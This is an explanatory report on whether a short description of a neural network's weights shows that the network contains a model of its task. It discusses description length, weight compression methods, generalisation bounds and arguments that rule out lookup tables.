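# Whether a short description of network weights implies a model-like internal mechanism

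## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on a set of examples. A large network has billions of weights, but they often hold much less information than their size on disk suggests. Researchers have compressed networks heavily using methods that include coarse rounding of the weights and training inside a small subspace (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*).

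Some people conclude that if a network does well at its subject and its weights have a short description, it must contain a model of the subject, because memorised answers would take up too much space. If this inference is sound, a compressed file size is evidence about how a network works, even without examining its internals. Whether it is sound depends a good deal on what "short", "description" and "model" mean.

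### Behaviour and structure

The inference comes from a debate in AI safety about what a system's behaviour reveals about its internal structure. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The research group Dovetail now treats the idea as a conjecture that still lacks a formal statement, and its *Agent structure problem* explains why the question matters in practice. If the conjecture is mostly true, observing a system from outside puts a bound on how agentic it is. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents internally, and those may be safer to build.

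In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) says an answer must show that a system which robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Proving only that the system acts as if it had them is not enough.

Lookup tables are the standard obstacle to inferring a policy's internal structure from its performance. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, imagines running every candidate policy (a rule that turns observations into actions) in every environment of some class, discarding those that do badly, and asking what the rest have in common. One of the remaining policies is a table that lists the right action after every possible sequence of observations. Any successful policy can be written as such a table, and Altair counts these tables as having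 no structure. He proposes an upper limit on description length, which should exclude the table because it needs a row for every observation sequence and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. If a compressed version of the table fits within the limit, Altair expects the structure of the compression to become the structure of the shorter policy. He hopes someone might prove, among other theorems, that well-performing policies end up containing a model of their environment. This report examines that inference, leaving out goals and planning.

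*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019), a paper about whether training can produce algorithms that search for good actions, contains an older version of the step. Its example is training on a single long, complicated maze. A list of every turn takes many bits, while a general path-finding algorithm takes few, so a training process that favours short programs might produce an algorithm that solves all mazes, even after training on only one. The paper claims only that a policy that uses the general features of a task is "one way" to get a compressed policy.

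Altair points out that in a maze without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the end. A program for that rule is very short and contains neither stored answers nor a map. So a program small enough to rule out a table of stored answers may still not contain a model. Altair therefore asks for a class of environments diverse enough that such tricks fail. This seems right, but it means that the inference from a short description to a model depends on the task as well as on the number of bits.

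Two recent theorems approach the question through behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which can be extracted from the agent's policy. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with n states and m actions, where every possible set of transition rules is initially equally likely. They prove that observing a deterministic optimal policy provides exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. A plain table that lists one of m actions for each of n states also takes n log m bits, and the theorem applies to a policy stored as such a table as well as to any other. Both results concern what an observer can recover from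 a policy, and neither establishes what kind of mechanism produces it.

### Description length and the decoder

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it to a stated decoder, which is a fixed program that reconstructs the object from those bits. Information already in the decoder does not count toward the description length.

Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with strings of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability the shortest program that prints it contains little more than the string itself. If the decoder already had those exact coin tosses built in, a single bit could select them. The description length would then fall by nearly 10,000 bits, even though the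 string would be just as irregular.

Kolmogorov complexity limits this freedom. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, in some fixed general-purpose programming language. Switching languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. If x has a program of p bits in language A, then a program in language B can run it through an interpreter for A, using p + c bits in total, where c is the length of the interpreter. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved this result, the invariance theorem, in the 1960s. The constant hardly matters for a very long string, but it can make up most of the total for a short one, and Grünwald warns that conclusions may then depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax.

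K(x) is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can return the shortest description of every string. A known description therefore gives only an upper bound on K(x), and failing to find a shorter one does not prove that none exists. The definition also sets no limit on running time, which matters when the short program is slower than any real network could be.

### Two-part codes

Most data contain both pattern and noise. Grünwald's remaining string has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other visible order. Suppose it has exactly 2,000 ones. One can describe it by giving the number of ones, which takes 14 bits, and then its position in a numbered list of all 10,000-bit strings with that many ones, which takes about 7,213 bits. The total is about 7,227 bits, compared with 10,000 for a literal copy.

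This is a two-part code, which describes a model, or hypothesis, H and then the remaining details of the data D given that model. Its length is L(H) + L(D|H). Nearly all of the length is in L(D|H) for the coin tosses and in L(H) for the repeating string, whose total length is tiny.

A short total does not show how much "model" an object contains. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that a hypothesis that permits only the data themselves always reaches the minimum sum, because it leaves nothing for the other part to specify. In the example, moving all 7,213 bits of position into the "model" would leave the total about the same. One therefore has to look for a split that is nearly as short overall and has a simple model part. Vitányi makes a related observation about K(x) in *Meaningful Information*, where he notes that the shortest description of any object can be a two-part code,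 with one part for a particular computing machine and the other for the program that this machine runs.

For neural networks, Shaw and colleagues put the code in terms of a sender and a receiver. Alice and Bob both have the inputs X, say a set of photographs, and Alice wants to transmit the correct labels Y. They have agreed beforehand on a probability α(h) for every possible setting h of the network's weights. Alice sends a setting of the weights, and then sends the labels in a code based on the network's predictions. The cost in bits is

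$$L(Y \mid X; h) = -\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h).$$

A label takes one bit to encode if the network gave it probability 0.5, but only about 0.0145 bits if the network gave it probability 0.99. At 0.99, 10,000 labels take about 145 bits in total, so Bob needs little information about the labels if the network predicts them well.

The number of bits needed to describe the weights, by contrast, depends on α, which Alice and Bob can choose more or less freely. Shaw and colleagues stress that each choice amounts to a different measure of description length, which shortens the description for some regularities in the weights and misses others. Any claim that a network compresses to a certain number of bits therefore depends on the choice of α.

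### Tables and models

A robot on a 10-by-10 grid has to be able to travel from any cell to any other, which gives 9,900 pairs of start and goal. One design stores a move (north, south, east or west) for each pair, at two bits per move, for a total of 19,800 bits. At each step the robot looks up the move for its current cell and goal. Another design stores the robot's position as two coordinates, updates them whenever the robot moves, and subtracts them from the goal's coordinates. The robot moves east or west until the column difference is zero, then north or south. The stored moves in the first design can follow the same rule, in which case nobody could tell the two robots apart by watching them move.

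The robot with the stored moves has a lookup table, a mechanism that stores a separate answer for each input it can handle. Harwood (2025) gives a useful test in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. A mechanism is a lookup table if, for every input, an inspector can point to a row and name the input and output that belong to it. A commenter on the post objected that tables and algorithms lie on a spectrum, since a program may simplify its input before looking something up. Harwood accepted that hybrids exist but maintained that one can still distinguish the part of a program that is a table from the rest.

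The coordinates are a small example of a model-like mechanism, meaning one whose internal states correspond to states of the thing modelled, change with them, and can be used to answer many different queries. The robot can use the same two numbers to work out its next move, its distance from the goal, or whether it is at the edge of the grid. The stored moves supply only the next move. To get distances as well, the robot would need another 10,000 entries or extra machinery to trace each route. This definition is close to Wentworth's idea of a world model as a data structure that takes in observations and answers queries from the rest of the system, although he leaves open what the queries look like.

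Real systems may fit the definition badly. A commenter on Wentworth's post described a planner that samples many world models and adjusts its plan slightly after each one. It never keeps a current best model in memory, yet it should arrive at the same plan as a system that does. It is hard to say whether this planner has no model or has one in a form that is hard to find.

Writers on language models often use "lookup table" more loosely. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks, so a task's rarity predicts failure better for the model than for a person. This is a claim about generalisation, and it could be true of a network with no identifiable rows. In the discussion of *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026), the stored items are small computations instead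 of answers, and one participant remarks that a large number of shallow circuits could themselves encode a world model. A size limit that excludes lookup tables in the strict sense may not exclude them in either of these looser senses.

### Short for how well it performs

A network that gives the same output for every input has almost the shortest description possible. The equivalent on the grid is a robot that always goes north and stops if it reaches its goal. A few bits describe this robot completely, but nobody would say it has a model of the grid. It succeeds for the 450 pairs in which the goal is directly north of the start and fails for the other 9,450.

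Shortness alone is no evidence of a model. The network must be short for how well it performs, and the two-part code compares the two by measuring both the hypothesis and its errors in bits. "Always north" takes almost no bits to state, but Alice must then send Bob corrections for 9,450 entries. The table needs no corrections but takes nearly 20,000 bits. The subtraction rule also needs no corrections, and it takes a few lines of code.

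Altair faces the same difficulty from the other direction. If the limit on description length is too tight, no policy within it performs well, because a ten-line program can do only so much. He therefore keeps the limit at or above the description length of a policy that is an agent. This is reasonable as a definition, but using it as a practical test requires some idea of how long such a description would be.

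### The weights, the function and the mechanism

The term "short description" is also ambiguous, because it could apply to any of three objects. The weight vector is the list of numbers in the file. The function is the network's whole input-output behaviour, whatever weights produce it. The mechanism is the set of stored items and operations that the running network uses to get from an input to an output.

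If a network's weights w have a short description, so does the function f they compute. A program that runs the architecture can compute f from w, so K(f) is at most K(w) plus a constant for that program. The converse is false. If a thousand random weights are added to a part of the network whose output the next layer multiplies by zero, the shortest description of the weights grows by roughly the length of those random numbers, but the function doesn't change.

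The mechanism is harder to infer from either. Both grid robots compute the same function, so K(f) is the same small number for both and can't be used to tell which one has the table. A short description of the weights doesn't rule out a table either. Suppose a network's weights store the 9,900 moves. A few lines of code can print that list by going through all the pairs, subtracting the coordinates, and writing down each move. The weights therefore have a very short description, and the network performs perfectly, but it still looks up a row when it runs. The decoder does the subtraction while unpacking the weights, and no part of the network repeats it.

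Altair expects the structure of the compression to become the structure of the policy, which is plausible when the compressed program itself is run. With a neural network, people usually unpack the code into ordinary weights before running it, and the regularity that made the code short may or may not be part of the network's computation.

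## How trained weights are given a short code

A weight code is any bit string from which a decoder can rebuild a network's weights, or those of a network that behaves almost the same. Some methods compress the trained weights directly, while others record the training run that produced them.

### Zipping the file

The simplest weight code is a ZIP file. Its decoder holds only a general-purpose decompression program and the software that runs the network. The forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* starts from a puzzle. If understanding a system means being able to describe it concisely, then ZIP, which shrinks network weights a good deal, ought to count as understanding, but almost nobody thinks it does. The post's answer is that one cannot look up one part of a zipped network without unpacking much of the rest. A commenter suggested that ZIP saves space for "kinda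 boring reasons", because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve and the standard number format wastes bits on numbers spread that way. One check proposed in the discussion is to zip both a trained network and random bell-curve numbers of the same shape, then compare the savings.

The number format determines where the waste is. Many current models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which identifies the two powers of two that the weight's size lies between, and seven give the fraction, which places the weight within that interval. The exponent can take 256 values, enough for numbers far larger and far smaller than any network needs. Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *ZipNN*, found only about 40 of these values in the language models they examined, and the 12 most common covered almost 99.9% of the parameters.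 A Huffman code, which gives common values short codewords and rare values long ones, cuts the exponents to about a third of their original size. The signs and fractions hardly compress at all, so a BF16 file shrinks to about two thirds of its size, and a file of 32-bit numbers, in which the exponent is a smaller share, shrinks to about 83%.

ZIP also searches for repeated strings of bytes and replaces each repeat with a pointer to the earlier copy. This search could in principle detect repeated structure in a network, but compressors that rely on it alone save nothing on most models. Hershcovitch and colleagues shuffled a model's parameters at random and compressed the exponents again. The compression ratio stayed the same to within 0.05%, even though shuffling puts the weights in the wrong places and so destroys what the network has learned. The length of a zipped file therefore carries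 almost no information about how the weights are arranged.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated in *LCT* that random numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to BF16 take an average of 2.545 bits per exponent. The exponents in the six largest groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, take between 2.58 and 2.70 bits. The sign and fraction add eight bits, for a total of about 10.5 bits per random number and 10.6 to 10.7 per trained weight, compared with 16 uncompressed. The commenter was right, since the random numbers compress slightly better than the trained ones.

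Training does not seem to create the saving either. In *NeuralZip*, Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) trained four networks from random starting weights and measured the exponents over the first 1,000 updates. The bits needed per exponent stayed roughly level or rose, depending on the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights). Bravo and colleagues suspect that the optimiser concentrates the exponents, but Zhu and colleagues derive the concentration from the number format. In their derivation, the probability of an exponent falls off exponentially on both sides of the peak for any distribution of weights without very heavy tails or an extreme pile-up at zero.

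Bravo and colleagues found that coding neighbouring exponents in pairs saves up to another 0.235 bits per exponent, and that using separate code tables for separate weight matrices also saves a little. Neighbouring weights are probably somewhat alike in size, which would explain the saving from pairs. Some popular models compress much better, to less than half their size, but only because rounding after training left many of their bits at zero. Further training usually removes this advantage.

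ZIP also misses regularities relevant to what a network does. Another commenter gave the example of a two-by-two matrix that rotates a vector. A single angle specifies the matrix, but its four entries look unrelated when stored as decimals. To rebuild the matrix from the angle, a decoder would have to contain the formula for a rotation, and a general-purpose decoder like ZIP's doesn't contain it.

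### Rounding the weights

Random noise is the main obstacle to compressing trained weights losslessly. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* explains that networks start from random weights and learn by a random process, so their weights contain a lot of random information that no file compressor can remove, though a lossy code discards some of it.

The usual lossy code is quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Using b bits per weight allows 2^b values, and a network with N parameters takes about bN bits, plus a little for the scale of each group of weights. The decoder holds the architecture and the rule that turns each b-bit number back into a weight. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods get language models down to four bits per parameter or fewer with only a minor loss of performance. At four bits, a model with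 eight billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes instead of the 16 it takes at sixteen bits.

Quantisation rounds the weights, which works because moving them slightly in most directions barely changes the network's predictions. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument that larger networks should tolerate coarser rounding if the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) curves sharply in only a few directions. Their measurements suggest that the loss does curve this way, but they can't yet explain why.

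The formula bN doesn't account for how much a network has learned. Qiu and colleagues consider a network with billions of parameters that starts from random weights and trains on only a few examples. It must have a very short description, because the starting seed, the training program and the examples are enough to rebuild it. But its weights are dense and irregular, and there is a limit to how coarsely they can be rounded. At four bits per parameter, a network with a billion parameters takes 500 megabytes whether it was trained on ten sentences or a large library.

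Some of the bits that are hard to compress come from the signs of the weights. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) reports that in three kinds of trained network, the pattern of plus and minus signs is statistically close to a series of coin tosses. A code that works only from the finished weights therefore needs about one bit for each sign (the "one-bit wall"). In a language model trained from scratch for the study, most signs also kept their random starting values. A decoder that already had the random seed for the starting weights could regenerate most of the signs with almost no extra bits, and would need corrections only for those that training had flipped.

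### Charging only for the update

Moving information into the decoder can shorten a code much more. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers language models adapted to judge text. Its decoder contains the entire frozen base model, a seeded scheme for building the adaptor (a small trainable addition), a rule for undoing the rounding, and a decompressor. Only the compressed adaptor counts towards the length. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise codes only the difference between a pre-trained model and the same model after further training on tasks with checkable answers.

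Leaving the base model out of the code length is legitimate for bounding how far the extra training could have overfitted. But it means that any rich model of the world or enormous table inside the base model adds nothing to the total. The short code shows that the extra training added little to a network whose own description may be very long.

### Repeating the training run

Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") never encodes the weights at all. Suppose again that Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of images, this time of handwritten digits. Both have the images, the architecture, the exact starting weights and the training procedure. Alice encodes a first batch of labels using the untrained network's predictions, which costs about 3.3 bits per label because the network can only guess among ten digits. Bob decodes the batch, and each of them trains a copy of the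 network on it. Alice encodes the next batch with the improved network, and so on. The total is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i} -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where p_i is the prediction of the network as it stood just before label y_i arrived. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area under the curve. Once all the labels have arrived, Bob can complete the same training run and obtain exactly the weights that Alice has.

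The code is short when the network learns quickly, because then only the early labels take many bits. Blier and Ollivier tested this code on MNIST, a standard set of digit images, in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). With their best network, the code took 4,100 bits for all the labels, about 2% of the uncompressed length, and the network classified 99.5% of new images correctly. A variational code, which describes the weights directly but only to within a chosen amount of noise, was six times as long.

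The method works much less well for language models. The message must reproduce the exact training data, and text is always partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would need some bits to encode it. Those bits keep accumulating after the network has stopped learning. When Qiu and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens (words, parts of words, characters or pixels, depending on the dataset), the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights.

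A common remedy is to subtract the bits the final network would need for the same data. This leaves the area between the loss curve and its final level, which *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats as the description length of the final model. Finzi and colleagues found that, for the Pythia family of public language models, this area grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, whereas the quantised size grows in proportion to that number. The area is only an estimate of description length. Qiu and colleagues point out that it comes with no procedure for rebuilding the network, so it isn't strictly the length of any code. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) studies a closely related quantity and describes the information it measures as "not semantic or representation-level information".

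### Sending only the corrections

Requential coding keeps the idea of repeating a training run but avoids paying for the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) had already adopted it as an explicit replacement for the subtraction estimate, and Qiu and colleagues give the full method. It uses two networks. The student is the one that the code describes. The teacher is usually a network of the same architecture, learning from real data. The encoder has both, while the decoder has only the student's starting weights, the training procedure, a random seed, the batch size and the number of steps. Each step then goes as follows:

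1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate training batches, using random numbers derived from the shared seed. The decoder can produce any member of the series from its own copy of the student.
2. The encoder works out how probable the candidates are under the teacher and under the student, and accepts one of them by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random sample from the teacher.
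3. The encoder sends the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The decoder regenerates that candidate, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

The decoder never needs the teacher or any real data. To illustrate the acceptance rule with a coin, suppose the student gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8. The encoder goes through the student's simulated tosses and accepts every head and one tail in four. Accepted heads then make up half of all tosses and accepted tails an eighth, so four fifths of the accepted tosses are heads, which matches the teacher's probability.

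The smallest possible average cost of such a message is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student's distribution P to the teacher's distribution Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log_2 \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

For the coin, the divergence is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. Sending one particular toss in a code based on the student's predictions would take a full bit. If the two networks assign the same probabilities, the divergence is zero and the encoder can always accept the first candidate. The student's code therefore grows only where the teacher's predictions differ from the student's.

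The accept-or-reject rule in the coin example is simple but somewhat wasteful. Qiu and colleagues prove that with a better rule, the average message takes at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits. The extra terms would outweigh the saving on a single coin, but they hardly matter when one message covers a batch of around a million tokens.

In tests on two text datasets and one image dataset, the method used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding, and fewer than four bits per parameter in total. For compute-optimal language models, which train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the figure was near one bit per parameter and fell as the models grew. Unlike quantisation, the method also produces code lengths that depend on how much there was to learn. It gave short codes to models trained on random strings or on endlessly repeating ones, longer codes to models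 trained on images, and the longest codes to models trained on text.

Qiu and colleagues compared how many bits models of different sizes needed to reach the same loss. As the number of parameters increased a hundredfold, the code became shorter, and for the larger models it fell well below one bit per parameter. Ensembles of up to eight networks showed the same pattern. Larger models learn more from each example, so they reach a given loss with fewer corrections. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the saving to extra computation, because decoding a larger model requires training one. They think a decoder allowed the same amount of computation could plausibly shorten the codes of smaller models too.

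Nobody sends models this way, because the encoder may have to search about 2^KL candidates for each batch. At one bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters trained in 4,000 steps needs an average of 25,000 bits per step, which would mean searching around 2^25,000 candidates. Decoding would be no slower than training. Researchers instead draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the lengths the messages would have had, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The reported lengths are therefore for codes that provably exist but that no one has written out. The total length never goes down, even if the student later forgets something it learned.

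### A guarantee about error

A short code does guarantee something, namely a limit on error for new data from the same distribution. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gives the reason, which is a matter of counting. Descriptions of L bits can pick out at most 2^L networks, and if L is small compared with the amount of data, it is unlikely that any of so few would do well on the data by luck alone. For n independent examples and an error rate between 0 and 1, the standard bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

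$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{error on training data} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a code of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most about 6 percentage points. The decoder may contain anything, as long as it was fixed before the data arrived. Finzi and colleagues extended this kind of bound to billion-parameter language models using four-bit quantisation, but their guarantee covers only fresh next tokens in the contexts the model trained on. Requential codes give tighter bounds, which improve as compute-optimal models grow. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) connect the bound to the prequential code. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the description length of the trained weights is at most the expected number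 of extra bits the prequential code uses to encode the labels, compared with the final network. On two standard image datasets, this excess also correlated with the gap between training and test error, at above 0.9.

The bound concerns how often the network is wrong, and it depends on the network only through its training error and code length L. A lookup table and a model-like mechanism that match on both therefore get the same guarantee. Producing these codes also doesn't involve examining circuits, the groups of weights that together carry out some identifiable computation. Huffman coding counts how often each exponent occurs, quantisation rounds numbers while keeping the loss low, and prequential and requential coding use only the probabilities that networks assign to data.

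### The code of a substitute

A lossy code for a network is an exact code for a different network. Quantisation produces a network whose weights are close to the original's. Requential coding produces a student trained on different data, whose weights need not resemble the teacher's. Qiu and colleagues state that their method gives "a lossless code for the student, not the teacher". They see no fundamental difference between this and quantisation, since both trade a little more loss for a shorter code, and both are lossy only to the extent that the new network diverges from the old one. They suggest measuring that divergence by comparing the two networks' predictions.

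That standard is sensible for judging performance but weaker for judging mechanism, because two networks can make the same predictions by different means, as the two grid robots did. Rounding the weights by a small amount probably leaves most of a network's mechanism in place. There is less reason to assume this for a student trained from scratch on its own output, although sharing the teacher's architecture and learning from the teacher's choices may well push it towards similar solutions.

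The figures of four bits or one bit per parameter are for substitute weights. Codes for the exact original weights are much longer. ZIP removes only a third of a BF16 file, and the prequential code was longer than the raw file for the 100-million-parameter models. If K(w) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the original weights w, a short code for a substitute w′ gives an upper bound on K(w′) but not on K(w). Inferring the original network's inner workings from such a figure therefore requires the further premise that the substitute works the same way inside, and the code provides no evidence for this premise.

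## Why a small program cannot store an answer for every input

A table of answers gets longer with every input it covers, but a rule stays the same length. A program that adds one to a number is the same length whether it runs on a single short number or on a hundred numbers with a trillion digits each. So if a program correctly answers more inputs than a table of its size could hold, it can't be a table. This is the most secure step in the argument from short descriptions to models, and the only thing it requires knowing about the program's internals is their size.

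### The smallest possible table

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood calculates how small a lookup table can be. He lets the table store short codewords in place of the inputs and outputs, and he doesn't count the program that translates between the codewords and what they stand for, so his estimate is generous to the table. A hundred inputs and a hundred outputs of a billion bits each would take 200 billion bits to store in full, but their codewords need only about 1,530 bits.

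Suppose the table has N entries, half of them inputs and half outputs. Some entries may repeat, since different inputs can have the same output. Let c_i be the number of times entry i occurs, and l_i the length of its codeword in bits. The length of the table is then the sum of c_i·l_i over all distinct entries.

The codewords can't all be short, because the program has to read the table without any markers between entries. Codes that allow this are "uniquely decodable", and their lengths obey the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

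$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1.$$

The inequality works like a budget. A one-bit codeword uses up half of it, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and so on. The shortest table spends the whole budget and divides it so that no small transfer from one entry to another would save any more bits. Harwood shows, using Lagrange multipliers (a standard method for minimising something under a constraint), that this happens when each entry's share of the budget equals its share of the table, so that 2^(−l_i) = c_i/N. The best codeword length is therefore log₂(N/c_i), and the shortest possible table has length

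$$L_{\min} = \sum_i c_i \log_2 \frac{N}{c_i}.$$

If all the entries differ, every c_i is 1 and the minimum is N log₂ N bits. Harwood's example is a one-million-bit program that seems to append a thousand zeros to any string it receives. N log₂ N reaches one million when N is about 62,700, which is enough for about 31,400 inputs and their outputs. If the program answers more inputs than that correctly, and no string appears twice among the inputs and outputs, it isn't a table of this kind. It might still compute a different function that agrees with the expected one on every input tried.

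A table is shorter when outputs repeat, so a tester can rule one out with the fewest inputs by choosing inputs whose outputs should all differ. The grid robot's table has 9,900 inputs but only four possible outputs. The formula gives this table a minimum size of about 165,000 bits, compared with about 283,000 if every output were different.

Yet that table took only 19,800 bits. It stored its moves in a fixed order, so each move's position identified its input, and the inputs didn't have to be stored. Harwood's formula therefore gives a minimum size only for tables that store their inputs, and tables that exploit regularities in their answers can also be smaller than that minimum. But the robot's table still needs two more bits for every additional pair of start and goal, so with enough inputs it too would exceed any fixed size limit.

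### A reply for every conversation

Philosophers had already argued about enormous tables when discussing the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 1981 Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could pass an hour-long test without any intelligence. Its programmers write down every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply.

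Block roughly estimated the number of conversations at 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe. He didn't think this mattered, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a single logically possible counterexample is enough to defeat a definition.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that a machine storing an answer for every input is logically possible, but adds a condition for intelligence that excludes it. Under his "compact conception", an agent is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Shieber uses statistics and physics to argue that conversation can test this condition, even though it concerns the inside of the machine.

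Programmers can store replies for a few hundred conversations in little space if they know in advance which conversations will come up. If the judge picks conversations at random, the machine must be able to handle a large share of all possible conversations, and their number grows exponentially with length. Shieber considers a machine that can handle fewer than half of them. The probability that it responds sensibly in more than three quarters of k random conversations is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

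Sampling also greatly reduces the number of inputs needed for Harwood's test. A table that covers fewer than half of the possible inputs and gives wrong answers to the rest has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering all 20 random inputs correctly. The tester then doesn't have to try 31,400 inputs on the million-bit program, provided that the function has more than twice that many possible inputs and the tester samples evenly from all of them.

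The physical part asks how much any machine could store. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, imagines a table that fills the observable universe, which he treats as a sphere with a radius of 6.9 billion light years. He assumes one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres, and calls this a gross overestimate. The total is about 5 × 10^183 bits, or 2^610. For the conversation, he assumes that English carries one bit of information per character and five per word, and that people speak 200 words a minute. That makes 16.67 bits of conversation per second, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations. Even with only one bit of storage per conversation, the table is full after

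$$t = \frac{610 \text{ bits}}{16.67 \text{ bits per second}} \approx 36.6 \text{ seconds}.$$

Because of the logarithm, the physical assumptions hardly affect the result. If the universe were ten times older, the table could cover only 0.6 more seconds of conversation. It could cover about 27 seconds in total if the stored replies had to reach the judge during the conversation, since no signal travels faster than light. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could cover less than six seconds. Block had suggested that infinitely divisible matter might allow unlimited storage in a small space. Shieber replies that the holographic principle, a result from quantum gravity research, limits the information in any region according to its surface area, whatever the matter inside is made of.

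The estimate is much more sensitive to how varied the conversation is. If the conversation carried only a tenth of a bit per character, the universe-sized table would cover six minutes of it. The argument is very strong for open conversation, but it may not work for a narrow task such as the grid, where the complete table of moves fits into 2.5 kilobytes.

### Prompts and parameters

In the discussion of his post, Harwood mentions that language models could receive more different sentences than they have room to store. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, but a model with eight billion parameters at 16 bits each contains only 1.28 × 10^11 bits.

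Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but a table that left them out would still be enormous. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge to messages of 500 characters made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and still counts about 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages for a single turn. Most of these are nonsense too, so Shieber's figure of one bit per character probably gives a better estimate of the number of plausible prompts. A prompt of 100 tokens has roughly 400 characters, which gives 2^400 plausible prompts, or about 10^120.

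The eight-billion-parameter model has slightly fewer than 2^37 bits. A table with one bit for each plausible prompt of 37 characters, or about seven words, would therefore fill the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters, the table would fill it at 44 characters.

Harwood's kind of table would not fit in the smaller model even if it covered only the training text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model trains on 160 billion tokens, and nearly every token follows a different stretch of text. By Harwood's formula, storing those stretches as inputs takes at least 6 × 10^12 bits, nearly 50 times the size of the model, not counting the outputs.

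These comparisons have to use the weights that the network actually runs on, since a short code can unpack into a long table.

The figures also don't show that a model responds well to every plausible prompt. Only testing can show that, and Shieber's sampling argument assumes that the tests are drawn evenly from the whole range of inputs. The questions people actually ask fall mostly in a small part of that range, so a table of answers to popular questions could do well on a test made up of them. The argument from size is therefore strongest when the test prompts are unlike anything in the training data, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

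### Policies that keep working as the environment grows

In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Winter Cross excludes lookup tables without setting a particular limit on program length. The paper considers an infinite series of environments, each larger than the one before. A policy's performance in an environment is its probability of success summed over every combination of starting state and goal. The policy's robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environments get larger.

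Cross assumes that every policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads the history and the goal as one string of characters. After each character it moves to a new state according to fixed rules, and at the end of the string it takes the action assigned to its current state.

A lookup table policy, in Cross's definition, lists actions for a finite number of inputs and takes the same default action for all others. The list can mention only a finite number of combinations of starting state and goal. In every other case the policy does exactly what it would do if it had no list. If V_n is performance in the nth environment, then

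$$V_n(\text{table}) \le C + V_n(\text{default action only}),$$

where C is the number of combinations that appear in the list, and so doesn't depend on n. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every policy with only a default action, it can't be a table of any length.

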